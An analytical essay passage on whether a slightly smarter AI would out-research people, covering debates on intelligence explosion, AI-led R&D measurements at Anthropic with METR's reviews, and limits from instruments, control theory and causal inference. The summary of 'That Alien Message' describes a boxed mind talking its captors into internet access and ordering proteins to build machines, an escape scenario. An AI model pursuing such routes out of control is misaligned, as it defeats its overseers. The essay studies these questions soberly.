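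Computers can carry out very long sequences of steps. Yudkowsky estimates that if people had kept up one nonstop conversation for the past 150,000 years, with a remark every five seconds, it would contain about a trillion remarks. A processor from 2013 could perform about a hundred trillion operations in a day, one after another. But he admits that each operation is very simple. An AI may need an enormous number of them for a single thought, so the comparison doesn't show how fast it would think.

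He also doubts that faster hardware will matter much, since processors' step-by-step speed had hardly improved since 2004. He expects more from better algorithms, which would let an AI reach the same thought in fewer steps. That would make the AI faster, but not necessarily better at choosing or solving problems.

### How badly human science scales

Yudkowsky thinks human science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. He sees no more relative change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists grew enormously. This is a personal impression, and he concedes that he knows most fields only from a distance.

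One of his examples is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team anyone in the world could join. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a fifth master advised it. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and he said he had never put so much effort into a game.

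Yudkowsky says the team played far better than its best members could have alone. It still lost, even though by his rough count it had about 10,000 times as many synapses as Kasparov. Many voters were too weak at chess to contribute much, and those with good ideas could share them only in words. An AI could give a hundred copies of itself the same half-finished analysis, and each could explore a different continuation.

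Yudkowsky later added a correction in a footnote. Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online forums during the game, so he was using the thinking of the thousands of people he beat, while they couldn't see his. Yudkowsky says this "weakens the degree of evidence substantially".

The game is also a poor model of a research community because a chess team can play only one move at a time and must discard its other ideas, while scientists who disagree can each try their own. A vote among 5,000 people is more like a committee that must choose a single experiment than like a scientific field.

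Yudkowsky considers several possible reasons why science scales poorly as fields add scientists. Problems may be getting harder about as fast as fields grow. He finds this plausible for Intel, which plans its products years ahead, but sees no reason why the two rates would match across a whole field. Or discoveries may have to come in a fixed order, so that extra scientists have little to do until someone makes the next one. If either explanation is right, he says, AIs that spread onto more computers wouldn't scale much better than people.

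His other explanations involve human habits. Old scientists may resist new ideas until they retire, as the physicist Max Planck complained. An organisation may have room for only a few "heroes", so other talented people stop trying to do important work. Universities may know how to produce people who publish papers but not how to produce scientists. He favours this kind of explanation, which needn't apply to AIs, though he says the sociology of science isn't his field.

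Yudkowsky lists other sources of waste. People spend many years at school before they can do research, they sleep, and many never work on science at all. He argues that because von Neumann's brain was not visibly much larger than average, humanity's brains should have enough raw computing power for seven billion von Neumanns in telepathic contact, but humanity evidently achieves much less.

If he is right, better coordination could be worth more than slightly better thinking. A million researchers achieve about 32,000 times as much as one if λ is 0.75, and about 63,000 times as much if it is 0.8. A million AIs no smarter or faster than people could therefore make twice as much progress as a million people by duplicating less work. But copies of one AI might duplicate more, because identical minds are likely to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes.

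### Civilisation as the problem-solver

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, made a broader objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that most of our intelligence is outside our brains, in books, tools, institutions and other people. None of the billions of people who have ever lived has designed a mind greater than their own by working alone. Chollet expected civilisation to produce AI that surpasses people, but thought such an AI would join civilisation as one more contributor rather than replace it.

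Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself, because it produces better instruments and computers for further research. Yet he saw roughly steady progress rather than an explosion. Physics, for example, didn't advance more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, although the later period had far more physicists and much better tools.

Yudkowsky answered in *A Reply to François Chollet on Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that surroundings can't explain the difference between species, since a chimpanzee with access to human culture doesn't become a scientist. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It started with only the rules and within three days surpassed what people had learned about the game over many centuries.

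AlphaGo Zero shows that a mind can sometimes surpass a civilisation without using its knowledge. But Go has complete rules and a definite winner, so the program could test each idea millions of times by playing against itself inside a computer. A biologist can't find out whether a drug works that way. The example therefore applies better to parts of mathematics and programming than to most sciences.

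Chollet and Yudkowsky largely agree that science has progressed steadily while the number of scientists has multiplied. Chollet attributes this to friction that would slow any self-improving system, such as the growing effort needed to coordinate more people. Yudkowsky attributes it to human institutions. We can't tell from the history of science which of them is right, because it so far includes only human scientists.

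Chollet's objection is most convincing against a single AI working alone. It is much weaker against a million AIs that read the same journals as people, use the same instruments and build on one another's results. These AIs would be a research community themselves, with their own division of labour.

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Robin Hanson raises a similar doubt with the example of the engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Engelbart had foreseen much of modern computing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up.

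Hanson doubts that travelling through time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Besides a few key insights, a tool needs thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson adds that information leaks out in most industries and rivals can then copy a leader's ideas, so a lead tends to shrink.

Yudkowsky replies that human brains overtook the rest of nature while Engelbart's team didn't overtake its industry, and he attributes the difference to how strongly each gain fed into the next. Engelbart's mouse made his engineers more efficient but not cleverer. His story is therefore good evidence that a few brilliant ideas don't let a small team outpace an industry, but weaker evidence about a team whose members think better. It is weaker still about AIs, because enough AIs could supply the thousands of small insights themselves.

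In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues from diminishing returns. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people have already caught the easiest fish. His evidence includes Bloom and colleagues' findings, as well as work on chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, where performance improved only about linearly as computing power grew exponentially. If intelligence improves in the same way, each further gain will need far more effort than the last.

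But whether progress counts as linear depends on the scale. In chess, each 400-point Elo advantage multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad's argument is also mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself at an accelerating pace. An AI that never improved itself could still out-research people if it was good enough and its owner ran enough copies. Diminishing returns do count against the chimpanzee argument if they apply to the step from an AI as good as the best researchers to one slightly better.

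### AI research as a test case

AI companies now use their own models to develop new ones, so AI research is a natural place to look for these effects. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI that "leads", the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

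Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 per cent of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI collaborates by doing large parts of a task under close direction. Claude hadn't reached AL5 in any area. Anthropic drew these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may be evaluating work that AI produced.

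The share of a project's work that AI does differs from how much it speeds the project up. Suppose 26 per cent of the work used to take 26 per cent of the time, and AI now does it instantly while the rest takes as long as before. The project then takes 74 per cent of the original time, so it goes only 1.35 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a job that haven't been sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. The true gain could be smaller, because people spend time supervising the AI, or larger, because AI also helps with the other 74 per cent and does work that nobody would otherwise have done.

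Anthropic has met this limit in its programming. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude writes more code, the time people need to review it has become the bottleneck. Anthropic had said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its growing use of Claude was speeding up its work, but that AI couldn't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

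The Next Web also describes a direct contest, again using Anthropic's own figures. Nine AI agents working in parallel closed 97 per cent of a gap in performance, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent. An agent is an AI that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a programming environment. The result is impressive, but it compares nine workers with two, and agents can also work quickly and without sleep. Testing the chimpanzee argument requires comparing one agent with one person given the same hours, which this contest didn't do. According to Mint, roughly 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, but that figure doesn't provide the comparison either.

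Outsiders have had some chance to check Anthropic's account. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined the company's private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant.

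METR published a second report on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. So two groups with access to much of the same private data can still be unsure how much AI is contributing.

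Earlier evidence was even thinner. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains how Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of its entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of independent work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Employees may notice things that a test misses, but this was a small group, and all of them worked for the company whose model they were judging.

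These problems affect the evidence in general. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. It adds that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that high test scores may not reflect what happens in real laboratories. They propose tracking other signs, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. If a company steadily shifted spending from researchers' salaries to computers, it would probably be replacing people's work with AI's.

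In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd judges that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress a lot. The Epoch Capabilities Index is consistent with this, because it kept rising by about 15 points a year while AI took on more of the work. AI's help may still have mattered, since progress might have slowed without it if new ideas were getting harder to find, as they did for chips.

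It is hard to separate better thinking from speed and numbers in this evidence. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, separates them in its mathematical model by including a variable for "research taste", which roughly means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The model multiplies taste by the rate at which a laboratory runs experiments, so researchers with 1.5 times better taste get 1.5 times as much from the same experiments. In the earlier example with a million humans, the same improvement multiplied progress by only 1.36, because that example's equation treated having better researchers as having more of them, who partly duplicate one another's work.

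Better taste therefore matters somewhat more in this model than in the standard equation, and it is very close to what "slightly smarter" means in the chimpanzee argument. An AI with better taste than the best human researchers would waste fewer experiments on unproductive questions, but it would still have to run the remaining experiments.

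## What better sensors and actuators add in principle

An AI that chooses experiments well still needs instruments to carry them out. Depending on how thinking and equipment combine, good instruments might increase what the AI gains from being slightly smarter, and poor ones might cancel the gain.

### What it means to amplify ability

Better equipment amplifies ability, making the two complements, if the same rise in ability adds more research output with the better equipment than with the old.

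Suppose a laboratory's projects each take six months of thinking followed by six months of experiments, so it finishes one a year. If its staff get through the thinking *T* times as fast and its equipment is *E* times as fast, a project takes 1/(2*T*) + 1/(2*E*) years. The number of projects per year is therefore

2 / (1/*T* + 1/*E*).

In other work, one input can replace the other. An engineer can find the drag on a wing by calculating it or by testing a model in a wind tunnel. If a firm gets half its results from each method, its output is (*T* + *E*)/2. The table compares the two cases.

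| Thinking | Equipment | Output if every project needs both | Output if either will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 10 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When every project needs both thinking and equipment, ten times as much thinking adds 0.8 projects a year with ordinary equipment and 8.2 with equipment ten times as fast. When either can replace the other, it adds 4.5 with both kinds of equipment, so better equipment doesn't increase the gain from more thinking.

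The figures are smaller for a slightly smarter AI. With a *T* of 1.1, the AI produces 4.8 per cent more than people when both have ordinary equipment, and 9 per cent more when both have the tenfold equipment. Faster equipment lets more of the AI's lead in thinking show up in its output, but its lead in output never exceeds 10 per cent.

If only the AI has the better equipment, it finishes 1.98 projects a year while people finish one. But people with the same equipment would finish 1.82, so most of this lead comes from the equipment. A small lead in thinking could grow in percentage terms only if the AI used the instruments in ways that people couldn't, such as by finding patterns in measurements that no person could interpret.

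### Hands and voices

Humans differ from chimpanzees in their bodies as well as their brains, so better actuators may partly explain human technology. A human thumb is long compared with the fingers, and people can press its tip firmly against a fingertip, as when threading a needle. Chimpanzees have short thumbs and long, curved fingers, which suit climbing. They usually hold a small object between the thumb and the side of the index finger.

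In the early 1990s the archaeologists Nicholas Toth and Kathy Schick taught Kanzi, a bonobo, to knock sharp flakes off stones. (Bonobos are the closest relatives of chimpanzees.) Kanzi used the flakes to cut a cord around a box of food. He also discovered that he could make flakes by throwing a stone at a hard floor. His flakes were cruder than those of the earliest known toolmakers, and his hands may be part of the reason.

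A voice is harder to classify as part of the body or the mind. In 2016 the biologist Tecumseh Fitch and his colleagues took X-ray videos of a macaque monkey as it ate, called and moved its face. They calculated that its throat could form enough different vowels for understandable speech. If chimpanzees are similar, they mainly lack the brain control needed to speak. Human brains have direct nerve connections to the cells that move the larynx, and other primates have few or none.

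Some apes learned to use hand signs or symbols instead of speech, but none learned to converse like young children. A better actuator therefore wasn't enough to give them language. Better actuators may still have mattered for our ancestors, because their hands, voices and brains evolved together, and a gain in one could make a gain in another more useful.

### Large brains without hands

Whales and dolphins seem to offer a test of what a large brain can do without hands. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that long-finned pilot whales, which are large dolphins, have 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, the main part of the cerebral cortex. That is almost twice the highest human average, 21 billion. If the estimate is right, pilot whales have more of these neurons than people but no technology, and their lack of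 hands could be one explanation.

The estimate is now in serious doubt. Mortensen and colleagues looked at thin slices from ten whales, counted about 200 neurons per whale and scaled up. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues instead dissolved half of a minke whale's brain and counted nuclei in the liquid (*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, 2025). They found 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex, compared with 12.8 billion in an earlier count from slices. They argue that the earlier team sampled too little of a very uneven brain, using 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices.

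Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also have a formula that predicts the number of cortical neurons from brain weight in whales and their hoofed relatives. It gives 4.7 billion for a killer whale and 3.0 billion for a short-finned pilot whale. For a brain of 3.6 kilograms, the average in the study of long-finned pilot whales, it gives about 3.5 billion, less than a tenth of the 2014 estimate. The same table lists 6 to 7 billion for chimpanzees.

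The new count comes from a single minke whale, and nobody has yet used the same method on a pilot whale. But if the formula holds, pilot whales have about half as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, and we don't need their lack of hands to explain why they have no technology.

Neuron counts are also an uncertain measure of ability. According to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, the evidence that they explain cognitive performance is ambiguous even among primates. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues add that a minke whale's cortical neurons have fewer branches for receiving signals than a giraffe's, and may use much of their energy to produce heat.

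Living in water makes the comparison even harder, because an animal in the sea can't light a fire and so can't cook, smelt metal or make glass for lenses, whatever limbs it has. Isolation is less of a problem. Long-finned pilot whales, for example, live in large groups led by females, according to Mortensen and colleagues. A commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests that killer whales and elephants have culture but may not have the anatomy to discover fire and farming.

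Elephants live on land in close social groups and have a very capable actuator, the trunk. Yet according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*, they are worse than chimpanzees at using tools. Controlling the trunk may also take many neurons. An elephant has about 45 neurons in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, for each one in the cortex, while most mammals have about four. *The elephant brain in numbers* suggests that the trunk may be one reason, along with the very low sounds elephants use to communicate. The minke whale has no trunk but still has a ratio of 17, so the trunk can't be the only cause of high ratios.

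None of these animals combines a mind like ours with a body that can't handle tools, so they can't show how much hands alone matter. Some people come closer, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking. In 1974, when illness had already left him hardly able to write, he calculated that black holes should give off radiation. He could do this because other people had built the telescopes, printed the journals and written down his equations. A species without hands would have had none of this help, but an AI without a body could have it. Nobody has yet detected the radiation from a black hole, because it should be far too faint for existing instruments.

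### What a controller gains from each bit

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on how much a controller can gain by sensing the system it controls. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers, or bits, needed to determine a system's state. A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has one bit of entropy, and a dial with eight equally likely positions has three.

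An open-loop controller acts without looking, like a heater on a timer. A closed-loop controller looks before it acts, like a thermostat. If Δ*H* is the amount of entropy a controller removes, the limit is

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*; *C*),

where *I*(*X*; *C*) is the information that the controller *C* gets about the state *X*. Each bit it senses can therefore remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than the best action without looking. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer treatment of the theorem, makes clear that the open-loop term is the most that such an action could remove from any starting condition, not just the actual one.

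Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the limit with a two-state system, such as the lamp. The controller can only leave it alone or flip the switch. If the controller doesn't look, the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off afterwards. If it looks first, it can make sure the lamp is off, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy. If there are two such lamps and the controller can see only one, it can remove at most one of the two bits of entropy, however clever it is.

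The switch and the view of the lamp are complements here, because neither can guarantee darkness without the other. If the controller had a button that always turned the lamp off, it wouldn't need to look, because the open-loop term would already be one bit. A better actuator can therefore sometimes replace a sensor.

Knowing the laws of a system doesn't remove the need to sense it. Touchette and Lloyd apply their result to the formula

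*x*(next) = *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*),

which is simple but can produce chaos, meaning that tiny errors grow very fast. With *r* = 4, an error doubles at each step on average. If a controller knows *x* to within a millionth, its knowledge is worthless after about 20 steps, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. To stop its uncertainty growing, it has to sense at least one new bit per step. A better mind that knows the same formula has the same problem.

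However, a better mind can waste less of the information its sensors deliver. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* calls a controller optimal if the entropy it removes by using sensor information equals the amount of that information. If people already used nine tenths of the information from an instrument, perfect use would add only a ninth to what they get from it, but if they used a thousandth, perfect use would give them a thousand times as much.

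The theorem covers a single step of control and treats every bit as equally valuable, though one bit about which of two drugs works is worth far more than one bit about a speck of dust. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a wider class of costs. But the theorem is about steering a system, which is a different task from discovering its laws.

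### Seeing what one's actions do

A related measure, empowerment, combines sensors and actuators in one number. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking why people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Their answer is that the corkscrew keeps options open. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions could carry to its own sensors at a later time:

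empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*),

where *A* is the action, *S* is what the agent later senses, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. If each action has one definite result, this is simply the base-two logarithm of the number of results the agent can bring about and tell apart.

A standard example is a maze of squares in which an agent can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. On open floor, one move can take it to any of five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Five moves can take it to any of 61 squares, or about 5.9 bits. In a dead end, one move can lead to only two squares, or one bit. These figures assume the agent can see exactly where it is. If it could sense only whether it was in the left or right half of the maze, its empowerment could never exceed one bit.

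The same limit applies to a laboratory. Suppose a researcher can give a cell any of 100 drugs but can see only whether it lives or dies. Each trial then gives at most one bit of information about which drug the cell received. A microscope that distinguishes 16 outcomes raises the limit to four bits. With that microscope but only four drugs, the limit is two bits. Adding drugs or using a finer microscope helps only if it increases the number of different effects the researcher can both produce and observe.

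Observing between actions helps, but it doesn't remove the limit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a form of empowerment in which the agent can change its plan as it goes. Over *n* steps, this empowerment is still at most *n* times the logarithm of the number of actions available at each step. In the maze, the limit for five moves is 11.6 bits.

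Understanding can raise empowerment without new equipment. In a building where half of the light switches work upside down, someone who can't tell which rooms have these switches can't choose between light and dark, so their empowerment is zero. Someone who can tell has one bit of empowerment. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that an agent's empowerment is at least as high when it can tell which situation it is in as when it can't, and is highest when it knows the full state of the world. Better thinking can therefore raise an agent's empowerment only as far as its body and surroundings allow.

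Empowerment ignores what results are worth, so it doesn't measure research output. A television remote with 1,000 channels gives about ten bits of empowerment, while a treatment that determines whether a patient lives gives one. Empowerment does explain why sensors and actuators depend on each other, and why precise feedback could help an AI. A commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* says physical skills would be much easier to learn with an exact record of each movement and its result.

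### What observation alone can't settle

Scientists usually want to know causes, and passive observation has a well-understood limit in finding them. Suppose a biologist watches two genes, A and B, in thousands of cells. Both are on in 40 per cent of the cells, both are off in 40 per cent, only A is on in 10 per cent, and only B is on in 10 per cent.

Perhaps A controls B. A would then be on half the time, and B would match it in 80 per cent of cells. Or perhaps B controls A in the same way. Both theories predict the same percentages, so counting a billion more cells wouldn't show which is right, and a better mind with only these figures couldn't tell either.

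An experiment can separate them. The biologist switches A on in 20 cells chosen at random. If A controls B, about 16 of those cells should have B on. If B controls A, forcing A on does nothing to B, and the number should be about 10.

Observation alone can sometimes reveal the direction of causation. Rain and a sprinkler can both wet a lawn, and knowing whether it rained usually doesn't help predict whether the sprinkler was on. But if the lawn is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on. When two unrelated things become related once we know a third, that suggests both cause the third. A careful analyst can therefore infer some causes from passive data, but not in the hardest case, where every variable is directly linked to every other.

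Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes, in the worst case, to find all the causal links among *N* variables. A researcher who can randomise any number of variables at once needs log₂(*N*) + 1 experiments, rounded down, while one who can randomise only one at a time needs *N* − 1 when there are more than two variables.

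The faster method randomises half the variables at a time. With four variables, a researcher first randomises A and B, then A and C. In every pair, one variable has then been randomised while the other was free to respond, which shows whether the first affects the second. A third experiment, in which the researcher only observes, settles the links still in doubt. The savings are much larger with more variables, as in this example with 1,024 genes.

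| Genes the researcher can randomise at once | Experiments that are enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| Up to 8 | 319 |
| Any number | 11 |

Better actuators thus reduce the number of experiments from 1,023 to 11. But Eberhardt and colleagues note that a researcher who can randomise only one variable at a time can't lower the number needed in the worst case by cleverly using earlier results to choose the next experiment. This approach can help in easier cases, and so can knowing something about the genes beforehand.

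These figures generously assume that no unmeasured factor influences two of the variables, that no effect loops back to its own cause, and that each experiment includes enough cells to show the true pattern. If there may be such unmeasured factors, a researcher needs as many experiments as there are variables, according to *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023). The 11 experiments would then become 1,024, even if the researcher can randomise any number of genes at once.

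### Three frames of a falling apple

In May 2008 Yudkowsky published the short story *That Alien Message*, which argues that a much better mind would need far less data than we expect. It takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards. One night the stars begin to flicker, at a rate of one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have received about 4.2 million bits, which they realise form a picture. A new picture then arrives every ten years.

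By the third picture, physicists have worked out a good part of the laws of the universe it came from. The pictures come from slow and rather dim aliens who are running our universe as a simulation and trying to teach us the word "rock". Humanity persuades the aliens to give it internet access, reads their physics papers and orders proteins from their laboratories to build tiny machines. From the start of the conversation, all this takes half a billion years for humanity but three days for the aliens.

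Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using what he saw efficiently. A superintelligence with a webcam, he writes, would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. General relativity is Einstein's theory that gravity is the curving of space and time. The summary in *SEQ RERUN That Alien Message*, a later repost of the story for discussion, makes the weaker claim that people could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames.

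Yudkowsky accepts a theoretical limit but considers it very high. On average, each bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Twenty bits could therefore pick out one theory from a million equally likely ones, and a single picture contains millions of bits. He adds that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with.

The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that the frames hardly correlate with general relativity. After a few frames, a clever mind could work out that there are objects in three dimensions and that the apple speeds up at a constant rate. Later frames mostly repeat this, however many pixels the camera has.

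Two falling apples even look like evidence against Newton's theory that masses attract each other, because they fall side by side without visibly moving toward each other. For apples of 100 grams half a metre apart, the attraction would accelerate each by about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal's figure is about thirteen times lower, which doesn't affect the argument.) In ten seconds, each would move little more than a millionth of a millimetre toward the other. By titotal's estimate of its force, a gentle breeze would push an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls it.

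Many other theories fit the frames. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. Newton's explanation requires a planet that is out of view and about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal also says that the apple and the grass in the article's pictures are computer graphics, made with software that includes neither theory of gravity.

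Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says only that general relativity would be under consideration, while titotal takes him to mean that the frames would make the theory reasonably likely. A mind that listed every simple set of equations would eventually write down Einstein's, but it couldn't act on them without some reason to prefer them to the rest.

Probability theory shows what the frames can and can't do. Let *G* be general relativity, *N* Newton's theory and *D* the data. Then

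*P*(*G* | *D*) / *P*(*N* | *D*) = [*P*(*G*) / *P*(*N*)] × [*P*(*D* | *G*) / *P*(*D* | *N*)].

The odds between two theories after seeing the data are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the data's probability under each theory. If the theories predict the same frames to within the camera's precision, that ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A mind that begins with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of Newtonian gravity over general relativity still has those odds after a million such frames. But one measurement that is 100,000 times as likely under general relativity would change them to 100 to 1 in favour of general relativity.

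titotal therefore has the better of the argument about the apple. Yudkowsky's broader point, that people extract much less from their data than they could, survives, and titotal agrees that an AI could find the laws of physics far faster than people did if it had the same experiments to learn from. The story supports titotal's point as well. After the first picture, physicists still have two main theories, and years of work by brilliant people don't separate them. The second picture does so at once. To build anything, its characters also need the aliens' experiments and laboratories, and much of their advantage is speed, which the definition of "slightly smarter" holds equal.

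### When thought can replace observation

Thought can replace a new observation when the answer already follows from what people know. Astronomers can calculate the date of an eclipse a century ahead because they know the laws of motion and gravity and have measured the positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon accurately enough. Thought can also replace a new observation when the decisive evidence exists but nobody has understood it. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Astronomers now put the difference at 43 arcseconds per century, or about a hundredth of a degree. Einstein explained it in 1915 without any new measurement of Mercury, and a better mind might have done so sooner.

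When two theories fit all existing data equally well, a researcher can't choose between them by thought alone, except by judging which is simpler or agrees better with other knowledge. The researcher can still work out where their predictions differ and which of those differences an instrument could detect. A slightly smarter researcher and a better telescope are complements because the telescope makes more predictions testable and the researcher is better at choosing which ones to test.

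Einstein's work on light shows both what reasoning can do without new measurements and what measurements add. In 1911 he calculated that starlight passing close to the Sun should bend by a little under 0.9 arcseconds, about the same as Newton's theory predicts. German astronomers went to Crimea to check this during the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out and Russia interned them. By the end of 1915 Einstein had completed general relativity and doubled his prediction to about 1.7 arcseconds. He made this correction by reasoning, since nobody had yet measured the bending. British expeditions photographed the eclipse of May 1919, and their measurements favoured the larger figure.

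## How far experiments limit research today

Einstein had corrected his prediction for the bending of starlight by the end of 1915, but astronomers didn't test it successfully until 1919. The fourth premise of the chimpanzee argument is that waits like this wouldn't cancel the gain from a smarter researcher. Whether that is true depends on how much of each field's time goes into waiting for observations, and on whether a smarter researcher could shorten the wait.

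### Telescope time

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky considers the objection that fast thinking is useless without fast sensors and actuators, and he accepts it for some fields. Parts of astronomy depend on space telescopes, and he writes that if all astronomers thought twice as fast, they would just be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". High-energy physics also depends on particle accelerators, which are expensive and slow to build. CERN, the European physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beam went round it in 2008.

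He adds that scientists who were smarter rather than faster might get more out of existing data or ask better questions. An AI that is only slightly smarter has only this advantage, so an example about doubling the speed of astronomers doesn't count directly against it.

Yudkowsky places theoretical mathematics at the other extreme, limited only by the speed of human thought. He asks whether it has therefore advanced further than every other field, and whether any achievement outside mathematics is as deep as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but he doesn't answer. The theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, so progress in a field can be slow even when it needs no instruments.

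### Laboratories that close at night

Yudkowsky thinks most fields are closer to mathematics than to astronomy, in that they are limited by researchers' thinking rather than by their instruments. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their machines, but most other laboratories shut down overnight so that people can sleep. He argues that nobody would leave the instruments idle if they were the bottleneck.

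A laboratory being empty at night is weaker evidence than it seems that staff time limits research, because experiments can continue after the researchers go home. A microbiologist who spreads bacteria on a plate in the afternoon usually has to wait until morning for visible colonies. Suppose each cycle takes eight hours of work and sixteen hours of growth. If the work took no time at all, the cycle would shrink from 24 hours to 16, and the laboratory would go 1.5 times as fast. Someone who knew only that the staff were there for a third of the day might expect it to go three times as fast.

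People in a laboratory also measure out liquids, repair equipment, look after computers and apply for money. When they go home, this work stops along with the thinking, and faster or better thinking doesn't fill test tubes any sooner. A laboratory may also close at night because it can't afford to pay anyone to stay. Closing at night therefore shows that most instruments aren't scarce enough to justify a night shift, but not how much of the delay comes from thinking.

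### Faster instruments

Yudkowsky also argues that people have had little reason to build faster instruments because researchers' brains are slow and nobody can buy them faster ones. If thinking became fast and cheap, he says, instruments would limit the pace of research, and a sensible investor would put money into improving them.

DNA sequencing shows how much experimental tools can improve. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 two decades later. But Yudkowsky concedes that sensors and actuators have generally improved more slowly than computers. Suppose a project takes six months of thinking and six months of experiments, and that thinking doubles in speed every eighteen months and instruments every five years. After fifteen years, the thinking takes about four hours and the experiments about three weeks. The project finishes almost sixteen times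 as fast, but the researchers spend more than 99 per cent of that time waiting for experiments.

Money for better instruments doesn't guarantee fast progress either, since building a machine takes longer than rewriting a program. Yudkowsky compares this delay to the delayed neutrons that kept Fermi's reactor slow. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an industrial explosion would be slower than an explosion in AI for a similar reason, because each round of robots building robots takes longer than a round of AI improving AI. It predicts that the first gains will come from AI directing human workers, which requires no new machines. A laboratory could benefit in the same way if an AI told its technicians what to do next and caught their mistakes.

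To address the delay, Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine that the locked box holds not a blind spirit but a whole civilisation, like the one in *That Alien Message*, looking for the quickest route to faster tools. A superintelligence in the thirteenth century might need a long time to build anything advanced, but one today could use existing data, commercial protein synthesis and cameras that record events lasting trillionths of a second.

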